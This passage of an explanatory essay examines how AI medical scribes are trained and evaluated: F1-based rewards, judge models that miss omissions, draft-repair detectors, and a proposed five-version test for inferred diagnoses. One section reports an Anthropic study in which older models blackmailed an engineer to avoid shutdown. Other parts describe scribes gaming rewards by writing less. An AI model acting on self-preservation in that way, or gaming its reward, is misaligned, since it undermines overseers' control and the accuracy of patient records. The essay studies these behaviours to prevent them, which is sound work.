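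- Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. Additions lower it.
- Recall is the share of the listed facts that the note includes. Omissions lower it.

The reward was ten times the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. F1 is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Within each group of three notes, training then made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

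The dataset contained 1,000 conversations, a fifth of which were held back for testing. On the test conversations, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899, recall from 0.646 to 0.692, and F1 from 0.732 to 0.782. On a separate public set of consultations, F1 rose from 0.753 to 0.788. In another version of the training, any note with an F1 below 0.6 scored zero, and the model reached almost the same result in two passes through the data instead of three.

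These gains are modest, and the trained model's notes still left out about 30% of the listed facts, although some of those may not have belonged in a note. GPT-4o also provided the scores for both the training rewards and the main results, so the model may partly have learned to write notes that GPT-4o scores well. GPT-5, as an outside judge, rated the trained model's notes better on completeness and brevity but almost the same on factuality.

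The instructions and the reward also conflicted. The prompt called for "guideline-aligned decision support" as well as a note, but the reward was calculated with the conversation as the only source of truth. A model that followed the prompt might add an endoscopy nobody mentioned, as in Augnito's stomach-pain note, and lose points for it.

### What "supported" means to the reward

The researchers counted a claim as supported if the conversation entails it, and left GPT-4o to decide what the conversation entails. GPT-4o's decisions determine whether the model learns to infer. Suppose a conversation about metformin contains ten facts, and a note includes seven of them and nothing else. The table gives the reward for that note, with and without "type 2 diabetes" added, under three policies GPT-4o might follow.

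| The judge's policy | Without "diabetes" | With "diabetes" | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only explicit statements count | 8.2 | 7.8 | To leave it out |
| Reasonable inferences are acceptable in a note but not required | 8.2 | 8.2 | Nothing either way |
| Reasonable inferences are acceptable and also go on the list of facts | 7.8 | 8.4 | To state it |

Under the strict policy, "diabetes" is an eighth claim without support, so precision falls. Under the most lenient one, it is an eleventh fact that the note should contain, so leaving it out lowers recall. The conversation, the formula and the patient are the same in every row. A developer could switch policies by changing a sentence in the judge's prompt, perhaps without realising that this would change what the scribe writes about thousands of patients.

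None of the three policies would teach the model to mark its inferences. The judge accepts or rejects "presumably diabetes" as a single claim, so adding "presumably" doesn't improve the score unless the judge is more lenient towards hedged claims. The formula also has no term for harm. An invented allergy lowers precision as much as an invented remark about the weather, and a model could offset part of that loss by adding harmless true statements.

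Jhaveri and colleagues point out that developers could weight the claims differently, to suit a clinic's house style or to make notes more complete for billing. Weighting them by harm would bring the reward closer to the decision rule. In the United States, where an extra diagnosis can raise a payment, weighting them for billing would probably move the reward further from that rule.

Developers could use doctors' own notes as the reference answers, since they show what doctors want, but those notes include things that nobody said. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, warn that a comparison with the clinician's note can count such things as omissions by the software. Training on that comparison would penalise the model for failing to guess. To separate real omissions from details nobody mentioned, the researchers had five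 judge models vote on whether the transcript supported each claim in the clinician's note.

They also developed a way to restore missing facts without inferring anything. Software lists the medical concepts in a transcript, finds those absent from the draft, and prompts a model to add each one, quoting the lines that support it. This recovered up to 7 percentage points more of the claims in clinicians' notes. However, the prompt calls for every supported item, including any that a clinician would leave out on purpose. In the 45 rehabilitation sessions in the study, therapists wrote about one word for every thirteen spoken.

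### Examples or reasons

Developers can also train a model on written examples of good behaviour. Anthropic has tested, on a very different problem, whether such examples work better when they include reasons. In fictional scenarios, some of its older models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop this, each judged by how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three such tests.

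| Training examples | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 scenarios like the tests, with the AI behaving well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the AI also explaining its values | About 3% |
| More of the same (about 85 million tokens, or pieces of text) | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About the same as the row above |

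Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times as large, even though the advice examples looked least like the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19%.

Some of this probably carries over to records. A model trained on thousands of notes that leave out an unstated diagnosis might learn only that notes about metformin should not contain the word "diabetes". It would be more likely to treat a suspect's "yeah" in a police interview with the same care if each example also included the reasons for the omission: metformin has other uses, the next doctor can't ask the patient what she meant, and the signer may not notice an inference. This is a guess, because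 nobody appears to have tried it with records.

Other parts carry over less well. The blackmailing models often recognised that what they were doing was questionable and did it anyway. A scribe that writes "diabetes" usually has no such conflict, because the word looks like the correct way to complete the note. Its fault is that it estimates *p* poorly or not at all. Explaining why accuracy matters doesn't provide what it needs, which is data on how many people on metformin have diabetes, or access to the file.

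Kutasov and colleagues also think that training directly against some narrow faults is sensible. Several of the errors in *One note in three* look narrow. For example, a telephone call never includes a physical examination, so a developer could train a scribe on telephone calls until it stops inventing examinations. Deciding what a speaker took for granted is a much broader skill.

### Catching the error after the draft

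A company can leave the writing model as it is and use other software to repair the draft. Abridge uses a detector that reads the draft, assesses how well each claim is supported and writes out its reasoning. Abridge trained the detector on more than 50,000 examples, some from public datasets on hallucination in general and some from medical transcripts, patient files and notes. A separate system then corrects or deletes each claim flagged as unsupported, or dismisses the flag.

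In Abridge's Prozac and Lexapro example, the first draft lists the drug that the patient named by mistake. The detector flags that the patient changed his answer, and the second step corrects the drug name before the doctor sees the note. Automatic repair makes most sense for this kind of error because the conversation contains the right answer.

It makes less sense for "diabetes". Abridge describes no option to mark a claim as inferred or to ask the doctor about it, although doctors can use a separate feature to look up the evidence for a statement. If the inference passes the detector, the doctor sees the diagnosis with no sign that it was inferred. If it fails, the word is removed and the doctor never learns that there was a decision to make. By the illustrative numbers above, both outcomes are worse than marking the diagnosis as inferred.

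According to Abridge, the system caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal test based on more than 10,000 realistic consultations, while GPT-4o caught 82%. This is a vendor's comparison on its own test with a general-purpose model from 2024, and Abridge now advertises results with GPT-5.5. The company doesn't report a false alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every sentence would catch 100% of unsupported claims. False alarms matter more here than in most software because each one can delete a true statement.

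### Judges that miss what is missing

A deleted fact is hard for other software to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measured how hard, using 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single error, which was a missing, added or altered fact. A judge model compared both notes with the transcript, and the researchers counted how often it gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would succeed half the time.

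The researchers tried eight versions of a simple judge. These succeeded 79% to 94% of the time on added or altered content, and 50% to 63% of the time on omissions. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic rewriting of the prompt made little difference. After such changes, some judges flagged more of the notes with omissions, but also more of the perfect notes. The researchers' explanation is that a missing fact leaves no sentence to check.

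Breaking the task into steps helped. The software first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and graded how important each one was. It then checked the note for each fact separately and flagged the note if a critical one was missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. When the judge was told to do the same work in one pass from a single prompt, with plenty of room to reason, it caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much but gave only a score, whereas the longer method named the missing fact.

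Even the better of the two methods missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Both did especially badly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an allergy mentioned only in the plan. The longer method caught none of the 57 such notes. The thresholds also failed on notes from commercial scribes. The single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a known omission, but also 44% of those in which earlier checks had found no error. After the researchers reset its threshold, it caught 32% of the notes with a known omission, with 5% false alarms.

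If a developer trains a scribe with rewards from an ordinary judge, additions will lower its score and most omissions won't, so the scribe can score higher by writing less. The reward that Jhaveri and colleagues used is better protected against this, because it also starts from a list of facts and checks each one. But checks built around a list of facts were worse than ordinary judges at noticing additions, so a developer needs both kinds of check.

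### One conversation in five versions

None of these tests shows whether a model adjusts what it writes to the strength of the evidence. A tester could check this fairly simply by taking one conversation, making five versions that differ only in what they reveal about a single fact, and having the scribe write a note from each. The tester would then record whether each note states the fact plainly, marks it or leaves it out.

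This table applies the test to diabetes. The results are invented, and each row represents 100 notes.

| Version | What the conversation contains | Stated plainly | Marked | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | The doctor says "your type 2 diabetes" | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| Strongly implied | Metformin, HbA1c, a yearly eye screening and a foot check | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| Weakly implied | Metformin only | 41 | 19 | 40 |
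| Absent | No metformin, no tests, no diagnosis | 2 | 1 | 97 |
| Retracted | The doctor mentions diabetes, then says, "Sorry, wrong file, you take it for polycystic ovary syndrome" | 12 | 3 | 85 |

When the doctor named diabetes, this imaginary scribe recorded it in 96 notes out of 100, hedged once and missed it three times. When nothing suggested diabetes, it fabricated the diagnosis in two notes, stating it as fact. Plain statements fell from 70 to 41 as the evidence weakened, so the scribe responds to evidence, but 41 plain diagnoses based on metformin alone are far too many. If 60% of such patients had diabetes, each of those statements would be worth −9 by the illustrative formula, and even a marked one would be worth −1.9, so the scribe should leave the diagnosis out or ask.

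Another weakness is that the scribe used the marks about equally often for strong and weak evidence, so a reader who saw "presumably diabetes" would learn little about how strong the evidence was. The last row shows that in 12 notes the scribe recorded a diagnosis the doctor had taken back. That is an error under any view about inference, but a judge that only searched the transcript for the word "diabetes" would approve all 12 notes.

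A single overall score would hide most of this and would also depend on the rule. Under a strict standard, the scribe is right in 65% of the 500 notes. If it must mark strong inferences and either mark or omit weak ones, it is right in 72%. If it may also state strong inferences plainly, it is right in 86%. The tester should therefore choose the rule before running the test and publish the whole table.

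The test avoids the worst problem with judge models, because the judge looks for one named fact instead of deciding whether anything is missing. But a scribe could do well on four of the five versions by writing almost nothing, so the tester should also count how many of the other facts in the conversation appear in the note and check that they are in the right section.

Someone also has to decide what counts as strong or weak evidence. A large set of real consultations in which nobody named the disease would be a better basis than clinicians' grades, because clinicians may disagree, as Abridge concedes. The patients' files would show how many of them had the disease, which would give an estimate of *p* for each version. The tester should also vary the drug, the disease and the wording, since 100 notes from one conversation might show only how the scribe handles metformin.

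If developers train the scribe on the same versions used in the test, its results will improve whether or not it has learned anything general. In Anthropic's experiments, training on cases like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on that test but did not help on the broader audit. So the tester should keep some conversations secret and include kinds of record that the training did not cover. In these, the fact at issue could be a driver's admission that he was speeding, or Tom's agreement to write to the landlord. If a scribe trained on clinical notes also wrote "[owner not named]" in the minutes, it would have learned something that applies beyond the metformin case.
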